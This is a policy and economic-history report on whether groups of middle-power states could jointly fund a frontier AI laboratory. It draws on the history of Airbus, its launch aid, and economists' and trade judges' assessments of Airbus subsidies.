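# Publicly Funded International Consortia for Frontier AI Research: Design and Feasibility

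## What a publicly funded frontier AI consortium is and why it is proposed

A publicly funded frontier AI consortium is a group of states that jointly fund and direct a laboratory to build or study frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the time. A handful of American and Chinese companies dominate frontier AI, so most proposals for a consortium are aimed at middle powers, which are economically strong states other than the United States and China, such as France, Germany, Canada or Japan. The proposals are usually called "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve countries founded in 1954, or "Airbus for AI", after the aircraft maker that France and Germany, and later Britain and Spain, built up to compete with American manufacturers.

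A consortium, as the term is used here, has its own research programme and staff and is backed by more than one government. Several more familiar arrangements lack at least one of these features. A national laboratory answers to one state. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sweden, Singapore and Spain have each paid for language models in this way. A subsidised company remains in private hands, and its owners may sell it, as happened when the American chipmaker AMD bought Silo, a Finnish AI firm that had used publicly funded supercomputers. A shared supercomputer, such as those that the EU body EuroHPC buys and runs, gives machine time to many users, who each decide how to use it. A regulatory agency sets or enforces rules for models that others build. These categories can overlap, since Tan and colleagues would assemble their consortium from existing national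 laboratories and subsidised companies.

### What a frontier laboratory does

A frontier laboratory is an organisation that can design, build and deploy AI models at the scale of the leading developers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names three technical inputs to this work: data, algorithms and compute, which is the processing capacity used to train, test and run models. Skilled people have to combine the three.

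Researchers begin by choosing the model's structure, data and training method, and they test these choices in smaller runs before committing to a large one. Even these trials take a lot of compute, and Sastry and colleagues point out that researchers without it cannot run certain experiments. Academic groups have fallen far behind industry in access to compute, which is one reason many professors have moved fully or partly to companies.

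The next stage is pre-training, in which the model processes a vast body of text, images or other material, much of it from the internet, while an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its predictions. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Pre-training requires thousands of specialised chips working as a single system, usually in one large data centre because communication over long distances slows the computation. The data centre needs a large and steady supply of electricity. Sastry and colleagues found that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, so a laboratory that caught up would have to keep buying more compute to stay level.

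In later training, developers make the raw model useful by fine-tuning it on selected examples or applying reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of output that human raters or automatic checks score well. This step also requires people to write examples and grade answers, and one estimate put the market for such data work at $5 billion in 2023. Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that later training typically needs much less compute than pre-training. Developers have since relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, so a consortium could not safely assume that later training will need so much less compute.

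Running a finished model for users, called inference, takes little compute per answer. Across millions of users the total is large, and by early 2024 inference already used most of the world's AI compute. A laboratory that only wanted to study models, not serve customers, could avoid most of this computing expense.

The outcome depends on ideas as well as chips and power. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had roughly the same amounts of data and compute as earlier researchers, but they had a better idea.

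### Four aims that proposals combine

One aim is to compete with American and Chinese developers. Tan and colleagues propose a "Public AI Company" in which middle powers would pool their national efforts, train models jointly and sell access to them through a single interface. They acknowledge the difficulty, noting that in July 2025 ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world market for consumer chatbots, while Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral, had less than 4 per cent of the market in France.

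Other proposals would supply shared compute. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) describes a plan to build "AI gigafactories" with public and private money. These data centres would each have around 100,000 advanced chips, for use by scientists and companies of all sizes.

A consortium might instead explore new research methods, on the view that the next advance will not come from larger chatbots. The European Future AI Initiative, which seven governments launched in December 2026, plans to work on simulation, learning methods and models of the physical world, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*.

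The remaining aim is to make development safer. Chatham House, a British policy institute, has examined the idea of a CERN-like body that would do safety research without building its own frontier systems. The body would also provide benchmarks, auditing tools and datasets on harmful bias, which companies may have too little reason to produce.

Many plans combine several of these aims. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, for example, proposes pursuing European frontier models, competitive compute and parallel research bets on trustworthy AI in one institution, at €35 billion over three years. Combining aims helps win support from industry ministers, university rectors and safety researchers, but it also hides conflicts between the aims. A company that competes for customers needs managers who can make commercial decisions, and Tan and colleagues judge that research consortia,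 including proposals for a "CERN for AI", have the wrong incentives for making products. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens call for nearly the opposite of such a company, an institute funded only by public money and independent of industry. They lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, and so speak for researchers who would expect to work at such an institute.

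Whether a consortium is feasible depends a good deal on what its members want from it. A safety research body that builds no frontier models depends on the companies that do for access to them, which Chatham House counts among the main hurdles. A consortium that supplies compute hardly needs a laboratory. An institute that looks for new methods could go years without a usable model and still be doing its job, but the same result would be a failure for a consortium meant to rival OpenAI.

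### The economic case for pooling

The argument for joint funding starts from fixed costs. A developer must pay for experiments and training before anyone uses the model, and the amount does not depend on how many people later use it. In *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, Reddel and Pataki (2024) argue that no single European company or country can afford enough of the best AI chips. Both also worked on the Centre for Future Generations' proposal, so the two documents do not provide independent support. Tan and colleagues similarly argue that a state that spends $30 million on a public model, or $500 million on a data centre, does not come near the leading laboratories.

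Model weights, on the other hand, cost almost nothing to copy, and a Finnish hospital that runs a model leaves no less of it for a Spanish one. Economists call such a good non-rival. A public good in the strict sense is also one that nobody can shut others out of, which is true of weights only if the developer publishes them for anyone to download. Models released this way are called open-weight. Tan and colleagues use "open source" to mean that the developer also shares the training data and methods. The public-good argument applies to the weights and the research behind them, but much less to the running service, because each additional answer uses chips and electricity that somebody has to pay for.

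A model that raises productivity in one country can also do so in its neighbours, so a government that funds one alone bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a model costs 30 to develop and is worth 5 to each of ten countries. No country would build it alone, but if all ten split the cost equally, each would pay 3 for a benefit of 5. In general, joint funding makes sense when a model costs more than it is worth to any one country but less than it is worth to all of them combined.

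The same arithmetic shows the usual problem with public goods, which is free riding. If the ten countries publish their weights, an eleventh gets its benefit of 5 without paying, so each member has some reason to stay out and let the others pay. Members could keep the weights to themselves or give themselves earlier access, but either would reduce the wide reuse that justified the spending.

Finally, when each state trains its own model, the group pays the fixed cost many times over and no member reaches the scale of the leaders. Tan and colleagues describe the result as a scattering of publicly funded models that hardly anyone uses. Some duplication is useful, because separate teams can try different methods and serve smaller languages. Their plan would allow for this by having members share the expensive pre-training while each country adapts the resulting model to its own language, culture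 and data.

This reasoning shows why someone should pay for a widely shared model, but not why the middle powers should own the laboratory, since an American company that published excellent weights would serve the purpose just as well. Advocates argue for ownership as a way to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. It argues that if states without their own frontier models adopt foreign systems, the supplier can withhold its best versions, change the terms or take data, and that if they hold back, they fall behind in productivity, science and military strength. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, raised the same worry in December 2026, saying that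 the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

Abecassis and colleagues believe that the middle powers have enough resources if they pool them. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes researchers who have already left those countries, so it measures the pool a consortium might try to recruit from and is little evidence of how many would join.

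One objection to a consortium is that governments can already download usable open-weight models for free. Tan and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the world does not lack good-enough open models, and they advise their proposed company to build demand for existing ones before training an expensive model of its own. But they observed in August 2025 that the best models were not open, and that the leading open ones came from Meta and a Chinese hedge fund. A country that relies on such models has no say in whether the next version is released, how good it is, or on what terms it is offered.

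The reply is only partly convincing, because no developer can take back weights that others have already downloaded. A cut-off would leave users with an ageing model rather than no AI at all. How much that hurts depends on how fast the frontier moves and whether the user needs the very best system. A ministry that summarises letters could manage with an older model, but an agency that defends networks against attack perhaps could not. The argument supports keeping some ability to produce good models outside the United States and China, but it does not by itself show that this ability must match the frontier.

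### How the two slogans entered policy

The American psychologist and AI researcher Gary Marcus made an early and prominent case for a CERN-like AI project in a 2017 *New York Times* opinion piece. He argued that university laboratories were too small for the hard problems and that company laboratories focused too much on narrow commercial ones. He wanted an international mission to teach machines to read, with the results as a public good. Marcus thought that deep learning, the dominant technique, would fall short, so he proposed developing new methods rather than expanding what companies already did.

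The idea of an "Airbus for AI" came from industrial policy. Peter Altmaier, then Germany's economy minister, backed it on a visit to Paris in July 2018. Chrétien (2018), who noted his support in *Artificial Intelligence*, was unconvinced and thought Europe needed better links between research, infrastructure, training and companies more than it needed an AI giant. In December, after critics had faulted Germany's own AI strategy for lacking vision and money, Altmaier told a digital summit, "We need a kind of Airbus for AI" (Schimroszik, Shalal and Busvine, 2018, *Germany seeks European cooperation on artificial intelligence*). In August 2019, he and his French counterpart, Bruno Le Maire, announced that they would apply the model of the European battery alliance to AI (Agence Europe, *Peter Altmaier and Bruno Le Maire want to create an "Airbus of artificial intelligence"*).

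On 18 July 2024, Commission President von der Leyen (2024) published *Europe's Choice*, the programme for her second term. It promised a European AI Research Council in which Europe could pool its resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". The one-sentence pledge did not specify what the council would own or do. In February 2025 she called the gigafactories "akin to a CERN for AI". The Commission first planned four of them, but by November 2026 the number had grown to seven, with about €30 billion expected, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

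The research half of the promise became RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which the Commission launched in November 2025. RAISE links existing institutions rather than creating a new institute. Its core was €107 million in grant calls, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025).

Hoos and Irgens replied early in 2026 that none of this resembled CERN. They attributed CERN's success to a founding treaty, independence from industry and from any single government, a governing body with a scientific and a political delegate from each member, stable long-term funding, a single site, and visiting scientists who later return home. A network of data centres and a set of grants have few of these features. It is unclear whether an AI laboratory needs all of them, since CERN has never had to compete with a private company. But they are right that the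 CERN label now covers very different things, so when a policy document uses it, it helps to check what the members would own and whom they would employ.

### What evidence there is

No group of states has yet built a laboratory that reached the frontier, so the evidence for judging the idea is indirect. Airbus provides the longest record, along with economic studies and trade rulings on its subsidies, though an aircraft programme differs from an AI laboratory in its pace and product. Comparison with other joint technology projects helps to show whether Airbus was typical or lucky. Current multinational AI projects are closer in subject but far smaller. Governments can use cost estimates to work out roughly what they would have to pay, but not whether the money would buy a competitive model. On ownership, safety and whether a coalition would last, there are mainly design proposals and strategic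 arguments, which critics can check for consistency but not yet against results.

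## How Airbus was organised and financed

Airbus began in the 1960s as an agreement between governments, operated for three decades as a partnership of national aircraft makers, and became a single company only in 2001. A new AI consortium would resemble the early partnership more than the present company. A founding government withdrew before the partnership had built an aircraft, and once the partnership had one to sell, it received almost no orders for more than a year.

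In the mid-1960s American firms accounted for 82 per cent of aerospace output outside the communist countries, British firms for 7.4 per cent and French firms for 3.7 per cent. *Technological Non-Co-operation*, Lynch and Johnman's history based on British and French government archives, describes what Britain, France and West Germany each lacked. Britain could build both engines and airframes but needed money and buyers. France had an increasingly successful airframe industry but depended on American engines. West Germany bought its aircraft from the United States and wanted to rebuild its own industry.

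### The 1967 agreement and Britain's withdrawal

Britain proposed the aircraft to France in February 1965, and the two invited West Germany to join a year later. The motive was partly political, as the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, hoped that sharing technology would soften French opposition to British membership of the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU.

In July 1967 ministers from France, Britain and West Germany agreed to begin joint development, and that September they signed a memorandum. The French state company Sud Aviation would direct the airframe work, shared with Hawker Siddeley, a private British firm, and Deutsche Airbus, a group of German manufacturers. Rolls-Royce would direct the engine work. *Trouble and strife*, part of Airbus' own company history, gives the work shares as 37.5 per cent each for France and Britain and 25 per cent for West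 Germany. The French and British firms already knew how to make jets, and *Introduction. Birth and Affirmation of the Airbus Group (1960s-1980s)* links their roles to earlier aircraft, the Caravelle and Concorde at Sud Aviation and the Comet and Trident at Hawker Siddeley.

The governments had promised less than the announcement suggested. John Stonehouse, the British minister who had negotiated the agreement, told Parliament that full development would start in about a year, and only if certain conditions were met, including purchase commitments from the national airlines. Until then, any partner could leave (Hansard, 1967). Stonehouse cited a forecast that airlines would need 1,000 aircraft of this type by 1985 and hoped Airbus would sell about 300 of them. According to Lynch and Johnman, British officials had earlier estimated that Airbus would have to sell 300 to break even, and did not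 believe it could. The manufacturers expected governments to pay the launch costs, subsidise production and carry the commercial risk.

Engines caused most of the trouble. The French had wanted an engine from the American firm Pratt & Whitney, which Boeing had already chosen for its 747. They accepted a new Rolls-Royce engine, the RB207, and secured leadership of the airframe for Sud Aviation. But in March 1968 Rolls-Royce won a contract to supply the American manufacturer Lockheed with a different engine, the RB211. Rolls-Royce concentrated on the RB211, and work on the RB207 nearly stopped. Two months later Boeing announced a competing aircraft.

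Roger Béteille, who led engineering at Sud Aviation, responded by redesigning the aircraft in secret. He cut it from 300 seats to about 250, partly because airlines were lowering their traffic forecasts. The smaller version, the A300B, could use any of three less powerful engines that were already available, which removed a large part of the development cost. But the new design no longer guaranteed Rolls-Royce the order, which was much of what Britain had hoped to gain.

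In April 1969, Tony Benn, the British technology minister, explained why he was holding back. He doubted that the market was sufficient or that development costs would be recovered, and noted that France and West Germany had softened their earlier insistence on advance orders and a European engine. He argued that financing an international project regardless of its prospects would harm European collaboration more than staying out would (Hansard, 1969).

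Historians weigh the causes of Britain's withdrawal differently. Lynch and Johnman give most weight to doubts about commercial viability, which the redesign and the dispute over engines made worse. The British Aircraft Corporation was also asking for money for a rival aircraft, the BAC 3-11. *Perfidious Albion?*, a more recent study, adds the state of the British economy, with a large trade deficit, a devaluation in 1967 and cuts to public spending. The diplomatic motive for taking part had weakened too. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, had told Wilson in January 1967 that countries could share technology without Britain joining the EEC, and he vetoed the British application later that year. His resignation in April 1969 removed the main obstacle to membership, so Britain had less need of Airbus as a goodwill gesture.

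France almost stopped paying as well. Its government said it could not fund Concorde, Airbus and a third airliner, the Mercure, at the same time. Henri Ziegler, the head of Sud Aviation, asked the transport minister whether he wanted to be responsible for putting 30,000 people, most of them French, out of work, and the government dropped the threat. Spreading jobs among the members helps hold a consortium together in this way, regardless of whether the project is good.

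West Germany, which had expected Britain to leave, offered to pay up to half the costs if France did the same. The two governments signed an agreement on 29 May 1969. Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a subcontractor to make the wings, with a seat at board meetings but no vote. Accounts of the wings' funding differ. Lynch and Johnman report that West Germany financed 60 per cent of their development in return for a fixed-price contract, while Airbus describes an investment of £35 million by Hawker Siddeley and a German loan towards a further £35 million.

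When Airbus lost the British government's money, it kept the British wing designers because their employer, Hawker Siddeley, was a private company and free to stay. An AI consortium built from national laboratories would not have that protection, since a government that left could take its researchers and computers with it.

### Partners who were also suppliers

The French and German firms legally established their partnership on 18 December 1970, according to Airways' *12/18/1970*. It was a *groupement d'intérêt économique* (GIE), a French legal form that lets companies run a joint activity while each stays independent. The Spanish manufacturer CASA became a full partner in 1971. Britain returned in 1979 through British Aerospace, a state-owned company that had absorbed Hawker Siddeley and the British Aircraft Corporation.

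| Date | France | Germany | Britain | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 memorandum (shares of the work) | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% | – |
| 1970, GIE founded | 50% | 50% | – | – |
| 1971, CASA joins | 47.9% | 47.9% | – | 4.2% |
| 1979, British Aerospace joins | 37.9% | 37.9% | 20% | 4.2% |

From 1970, these figures are ownership shares. They also roughly indicated how much of the work each country could expect, although the split varied by aircraft.

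Béteille divided the first aircraft by component. France made the cockpit, the control systems and the lower centre section of the fuselage, and the German firms made most of the rest of the fuselage. Hawker Siddeley built the wings, a Dutch manufacturer made the wings' moving parts, and CASA built the horizontal tail. Felix Kracht, who organised production, wanted each task done once and in one place. This avoided the duplication of having each country build whole aircraft, and the partners became very good at making their own parts. It also meant that Airbus could not easily replace a supplier, because the supplier was usually one of its owners.

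The GIE's central organisation in Toulouse sold the aircraft, looked after customers and coordinated the design, but it owned few factories. The partners made the parts in their own plants and sold them to the GIE at negotiated prices. Once the GIE had paid for the parts and its central organisation, the partners divided any surplus or loss from aircraft sales according to their shares. Lynch and Johnman note that the GIE did not have to publish accounts or pay tax. Each partner recorded its costs and profits in its own books. Partners could not make aircraft that competed with the Airbus range, a condition that a company such as Mistral might find hard to accept in an AI consortium.

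The partners were jointly liable for the GIE's debts, so a creditor could claim the whole amount from any one of them. This mattered to airlines, which need spare parts and technical support for decades and had little reason to trust a new manufacturer. They could rely instead on the partners, which were large companies, most of them backed by a government.

The arrangement was much less effective at controlling costs. If British Aerospace added $1 million to the price of a set of wings, it would receive all of that as a supplier and lose only $200,000 as the owner of a fifth of the GIE. The other partners would bear the remaining $800,000. A partner with 37.9 per cent would still gain about $620,000 from the same increase. Every partner therefore had a reason to ask for high prices and to resist the others' prices. Negotiation kept this within limits, but nobody at the centre could see what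 the parts cost to make. Once a price was fixed, a partner that found a cheaper method could keep the saving, so Airbus might not be able to pass it on to aircraft buyers.

Outsiders could not easily measure how much money this wasted. USITC's *The Changing Structure of the Global Large Civil Aircraft Industry and Market*, a study the American trade agency began in 1997 at Congress's request, concluded that restructuring could significantly lower Airbus's costs if it succeeded. By then the partners had worked through the GIE for more than 25 years, so the consortium could evidently survive this weakness.

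### How launch aid worked

A manufacturer has to spend heavily for years before it delivers a new aircraft, and it may never sell enough of them to recover the money. Launch aid moved part of that risk to governments. When the partners agreed on a new model, each government lent money to its national manufacturer for that company's share of the development. The manufacturer repaid the loan through a levy on each aircraft delivered, so no repayment was due until deliveries began. If the aircraft sold badly, the government did not get all its money back.

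USTR, which represents the United States in trade disputes, described these loans as unsecured, with interest at zero or below the market rate. It said that governments extended the balance indefinitely or forgave it when sales fell short. USTR was making a case against Airbus, so its wording is not neutral, but the European side did not hide that repayment depended on sales, which is the defining feature of launch aid.

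Governments covered most of the development cost of the early aircraft. A 1992 agreement between the United States and the European Community, which the congressional auditor GAO later reviewed, limited such support to a third. A British case from the late 1990s fits that limit. The Independent's *Government rules out launch aid for new Airbus jet* reports that the British government refused British Aerospace £120 million for a new version of the A340, a programme costing £1.76 billion. If British Aerospace's share of the cost matched its one-fifth stake, that share was about £350 million, and £120 million would have covered roughly a third of it. The company told its partners that it would pay its share anyway, which suggests that by then it did not always need launch aid.

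This invented example shows how much the governments' repayment depends on sales. An aircraft costs €3 billion to develop, and governments lend €1 billion of this without interest. The manufacturers pay a levy of €2.5 million per aircraft, so they repay the loan after 400 deliveries. Deliveries begin in the seventh year and continue at a steady rate for ten years. The last column gives the value of the payments on the day the governments lend the money, discounted at 5 per cent a year.

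| Aircraft delivered | Total levies | Value when the loan is made |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | €250 million | €144 million |
| 400 | €1,000 million | €576 million |
| 800, levy ends once the loan is repaid | €1,000 million | €646 million |
| 800, levy continues on every aircraft | €2,000 million | €1,152 million |

With 100 sales, the governments lose three-quarters of their money, before counting the cost of waiting. With 400 sales, they recover the full sum, but because it comes back late and without interest, they have in effect given away more than €400 million. They come out ahead only in the last case, where they keep collecting after the loan is repaid. A government that finances a risky project this way needs a share of the successes to make up for the failures. Economists and trade judges have argued for decades over whether the real loans achieved this and whether they were lawful.

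Launch aid also affects which projects go ahead. A manufacturer that does not have to repay the loan if sales are poor will take risks that it would avoid with a bank loan. Governments intended this, since private lenders would not have financed a newcomer competing with Boeing. But these terms also make it easier to launch an aircraft that few airlines want, and the best protection is to make the manufacturer put in enough of its own money to be careful.

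### From unsold aircraft to the A320

The A300 entered service in 1974, soon after a sharp rise in oil prices had hurt airlines. From late 1975 to the spring of 1977 Airbus sold almost none, and finished aircraft stood unsold outside the factory in Toulouse. The French and German governments kept funding the programme, which a private company with impatient shareholders might well have closed.

Airbus's breakthrough came in the United States, where it lent Eastern Airlines four A300s rent-free for six months in 1977 and won an order for 23 in 1978. Orders from Air France and Lufthansa had kept the production line going but had done little to convince other airlines, which could suspect those two, but not Eastern, of buying for patriotic reasons. An AI laboratory that sold only to its members' ministries would face the same doubt about the quality of its models.

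Airbus launched the A320 in 1984, and it entered service in 1988. It was smaller than the A300, competed with Boeing's best-selling 737, and was the first airliner of its kind to send the pilot's commands to the control surfaces through digital electronics. The GIE reported its first operating profit around 1990, about twenty years after its founding. The date of that profit is weak evidence of the return on public money, because the partners kept much of their cost and profit in their own books and governments had provided part of their capital on easy terms.

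Airbus eventually delivered 561 A300s, nearly twice the 300 that Stonehouse had hoped for, but this took until 2007. *Perfidious Albion?* reports that Airbus delivered 863 aircraft in 2019, compared with Boeing's 345, mostly thanks to the A320 family. That year exaggerates the gap because Boeing was in the middle of the 737 Max crisis. People who call Britain's decision in 1969 a blunder are judging it by results that came decades later. Benn was right that the market was weak at first, but he did not foresee that France and West Germany would keep funding Airbus until it built the aircraft that succeeded.

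### One company, and the A380 wiring

By the late 1990s the partners had several reasons to give up the GIE. Boeing had merged with McDonnell Douglas, the other large American manufacturer, in 1997. Airbus was also planning the A380, which would be the largest airliner ever built. It would find it easier to raise money and control costs if one management could see all the accounts and decide where the work should go.

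The change took place in two steps. In July 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged to form EADS, which held 80 per cent of Airbus, while BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, kept 20 per cent. EADS and BAE would then transfer all their Airbus assets and activities to a new company. The partners had announced this deal in June, and the European Commission approved the company in October, as the Los Angeles Times' *EU OKs Airbus Integrated Co. to Rival Boeing* (2000) reported. The new company began work in 2001.

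The first step, the EADS merger, changed little on its own. Energy Daily quoted the official statement on the merger as saying that BAE kept its veto over the consortium's strategic decisions and that the division of work among the partners stayed the same. Airbus still had to negotiate with its owners over the price of each part until the partners handed over their factories.

Much of the old division remained when Airbus built the A380. Each A380 contains around 500 kilometres of wiring. Engineers in Hamburg designed the cable bundles for parts of the fuselage with an older version of the design software than their colleagues in Toulouse used, and the two versions did not exchange data properly. When workers in Toulouse began to install the cables, many did not fit. Technicians had to redo much of the work by hand, and the programme fell about two years behind. In October 2006 EADS estimated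 that the delays would reduce its profits by €4.8 billion by 2010.

A single company had owned both sites for five years by then, but the legal merger had not been enough to get the engineers using the same tools. National politics also continued to matter. BAE sold its stake in 2006, and during the crisis Chancellor Angela Merkel said that Germany was examining every option for keeping its weight among the shareholders equal to France's, according to FlightGlobal. International ownership explains only part of the A380's trouble, however, because very complex products are often late. Boeing's 787 was about three years late, although Boeing had only one home government. Airbus stopped making the A380 in 2021 because airlines had come to prefer smaller aircraft with two engines, not because of the wiring.

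### How far the aircraft market resembles AI

Airbus had the advantage of selling to few buyers. When the three governments argued over engines in 1967, they asked five airlines which engine they preferred. Generative AI has hundreds of millions of users, and Tan and colleagues conclude that governments will find it much harder to organise demand and will have to concentrate on supply, by paying for compute, researchers and models. Their conclusion holds for consumers, but less so for hospitals, schools, ministries and armed forces, which governments pay for and which could together promise to buy a certain amount.

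Several important European airlines were also state-owned. That gave Airbus its first customers, but the governments' influence had limits. Four of the five airlines preferred the Pratt & Whitney engine to the Rolls-Royce engine that Britain wanted, and Air France made its acceptance of the Rolls-Royce conditional on running costs. If a government required its civil servants to use a mediocre chatbot, they would probably resist too, and many could use a better one on their own phones.

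The analogy is weakest on product life. Airbus took about seven years to get from the 1967 memorandum to an aircraft in service, and its target had moved little in that time. It has sold versions of the A320 for more than three decades. Leading AI developers release new models every few months, so the frontier would have moved on long before a laboratory that took seven years over its first model had finished it. Launch aid would also need a different form. A levy spread over ten years of sales would not work for a model that customers abandon after one or two, so governments would have to take a share of the laboratory's total revenue instead, and lend it money for the next model before it had repaid the loan for the last. The faster pace does have one benefit for a newcomer, because a company that pays for AI by use can often change its supplier within weeks, whereas an airline that has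 bought a fleet of Boeings keeps it for twenty years.

Europe's existing manufacturers were small by American standards, but they had built passenger jets. The middle powers have comparable organisations in AI. Tan and colleagues name Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and public laboratories in Spain and Japan as possible partners, all of which have experience with large models or the computers that run them. Dividing the work would be harder than it was at Airbus. A wing can be built separately because engineers can specify in advance where it will join the fuselage. Pre-training is a single computation, so the partners could not each train a part and combine the results. They could instead divide the stages, with one partner preparing data, another running the training and others testing the model or adapting it to local languages. They would then need common tools for each handover,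 of the kind that Hamburg and Toulouse lacked.

Airbus never became fully independent of the United States. Its first aircraft flew with General Electric engines, and buying them saved money and years of work. A consortium could defend using American chips in the same way. But Béteille could choose between three engine makers, one of them British, while a buyer of advanced AI chips depends heavily on one American company, Nvidia. The US government has also restricted exports of such chips, which makes this dependence politically riskier.

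Open-weight models have no equivalent in the aircraft industry. As Tan and colleagues point out, a newcomer in 1965 could not copy a Boeing 707. Starting from an open-weight model lowers the cost of entry but makes it harder to charge customers, who can download the same model themselves.

Entering frontier AI, like entering the market for large airliners, requires spending that few organisations can afford. Boeing's 747 programme cost $1 billion to $2 billion in the late 1960s, or about $10 billion to $20 billion in today's money by Tan and colleagues' estimate. Airbus is good evidence that several governments can finance such an entry together and stay with it through long periods of loss, but much weaker evidence that they could do so at the pace of AI development.

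Airbus is also only one case, and advocates picked it because it succeeded. In the same years, two of the same countries, Britain and France, built Concorde, which lost a huge amount of money. France also paid for most of the Mercure, of which airlines bought ten. In 1970, someone looking for a model of European cooperation could as easily have chosen Concorde, which had a binding treaty, strong political support and excellent engineers.

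## What economists and trade judges found about Airbus subsidies

Airbus's sales show that European governments created a manufacturer that lasted, but not whether Europe got back more than it spent or who else gained and lost. Economists have tried to work this out by estimating what the aircraft market would have looked like without Airbus. Judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) had to decide only whether the support broke trade rules and harmed Boeing. A subsidy can leave the public better off and still be unlawful, so the economists and the judges could both be right even where they seem to disagree.

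### How a subsidy can create a competitor

A company that already sells an airliner has lower costs than a newcomer because it has already paid for development and its workers have learned to build the aircraft more cheaply. Baldwin and Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, assumed that production cost fell by 0.2 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the number built so far, so each doubling cut it by about 13 per cent. They concluded that the world market never supported more than two makers of closely similar aircraft, and perhaps only one without government help. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas both lost money when they built three-engine jets of about the same size.

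Suppose that an American company is the only maker of one type of airliner. Development cost it $5 billion, and each aircraft costs $40 million to build. No airline would pay $100 million, but airlines buy ten more aircraft for every $1 million the price falls below that. The company earns most by charging $70 million and selling 300. If a European company with the same costs enters, and each company chooses the most profitable output given the other's, the price falls to $60 million and each sells 200.

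| | American maker alone | Both makers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an aircraft | $70 million | $60 million | –$10 million |
| Aircraft sold | 300 | 400 | +100 |
| American maker's profit, before development | $9 billion | $4 billion | –$5 billion |
| European maker's profit, before development | – | $4 billion | +$4 billion |
| Value of the aircraft to airlines, less the price | $4.5 billion | $8 billion | +$3.5 billion |

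The European company also has to spend $5 billion on development, so it would lose $1 billion, and no private investor would back it. A government grant of $1 billion lets it break even. The world is $2.5 billion worse off, because the second development costs $5 billion and the extra 100 aircraft are worth only $2.5 billion more to airlines than they cost to build. Europe still gains if its airlines buy 40 per cent of the aircraft, because they save $1.4 billion, which is more than the grant, but it loses if they buy only 20 per cent and save $0.7 billion.

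A subsidy could achieve more if the American company had not yet spent its $5 billion. A firm promise of European support might then persuade it to stay out, since it too would lose $1 billion by sharing the market. The European company would be the only maker and earn $4 billion after development, though airlines would still pay $70 million. Much of the economic theory of the 1980s focused on this possibility. Baldwin and Krugman point out that the A300 did not keep Boeing out, because Boeing launched its competing 767 anyway.

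The case for a subsidy weakens as the number of makers grows. In the same example, a third company would bring the price down only to $55 million. It would need a grant of $2.75 billion, which is more than the roughly $2.1 billion that airlines in all countries together would gain. Frontier AI already has several developers, so a consortium that sold similar models would be more like this third company than like Airbus in the 1970s.

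### Who paid for the A300 and who gained

Baldwin and Krugman applied this reasoning to the A300 and the 767, which they treated as interchangeable. They modelled launch aid, the loans that Airbus repaid only out of sales, as an investment by governments willing to accept a low return. In the model, each company spent $1.5 billion on development. Boeing spent it in the year its deliveries began, but Airbus spent it in 1974 and sold few aircraft until 1979, which made its project much less profitable. They then fitted the model to the market of 1984, when airlines took 48 of these aircraft at about $50 million each and Airbus had just under 40 per cent of sales. To do this, they had to assume that Airbus's production costs were 17 per cent higher than Boeing's for the same number of aircraft.

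In the model, Airbus lost money on the A300 even when its investors required no return. If the governments could have earned 5 per cent a year elsewhere, the project cost them about $1.5 billion in 1974 dollars. Boeing had sometimes suggested a figure of $10 billion to $12 billion.

To estimate the effect of this money, Baldwin and Krugman ran the model again without Airbus. In the version they considered more realistic, airlines that would have bought A300s from 1979 to 1981 wait for the 767, and Boeing charges them about a third more than it would have with Airbus as a competitor.

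| Group | Effect of Airbus's entry, in 1974 dollars |
|---|---|
| European taxpayers | –$1.5 billion |
| European airlines and passengers | +$1.4 billion |
| American airlines and passengers | +$2.3 billion |
| Airlines and passengers elsewhere | +$1.8 billion |
| Boeing | –$5.3 billion |

Europe roughly broke even on the Airbus subsidies, the United States lost about $3 billion, and other countries gained without paying anything. Europe's return came almost entirely from cheaper aircraft rather than Airbus's profits, and about three-quarters of the savings went to airlines outside Europe. If an AI consortium lowered prices, its members would likewise underestimate their own benefit if they looked only at the laboratory's accounts.

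The result for Europe depends heavily on how strongly airlines respond to prices. Baldwin and Krugman assumed that a 1 per cent price increase would reduce purchases by 2 per cent. They had found no direct estimate of this response and based their figure partly on a guess. If purchases fall by 1.57 per cent instead, the subsidy shrinks to $0.3 billion and European airlines gain nearly $2 billion. If they fall by 2.5 per cent, the subsidy grows to around $2 billion and the gain falls to about $1 billion. The result also depends on the return that governments could have earned elsewhere. Europe gains about $0.5 billion if that return is 3 per cent and loses almost $0.9 billion if it is 10 per cent. The American loss is more robust, since it appeared at every price response Baldwin and Krugman tried.

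Two economists published comments with the study. Richard Harris objected that it treated Boeing as unsubsidised, although many people outside the United States thought that military contracts helped pay for Boeing's research. Catherine Mann pointed out that McDonnell Douglas might have built a competing aircraft if Airbus had not. In that case, airlines would have had a choice of suppliers anyway, and Airbus deserves less credit for the lower prices. But she also argued that companies carry experience over from one generation of aircraft to the next. The study leaves this out, which is a serious gap, because it counts the whole cost of getting started against the A300 and none of the benefits from the much more successful A320.

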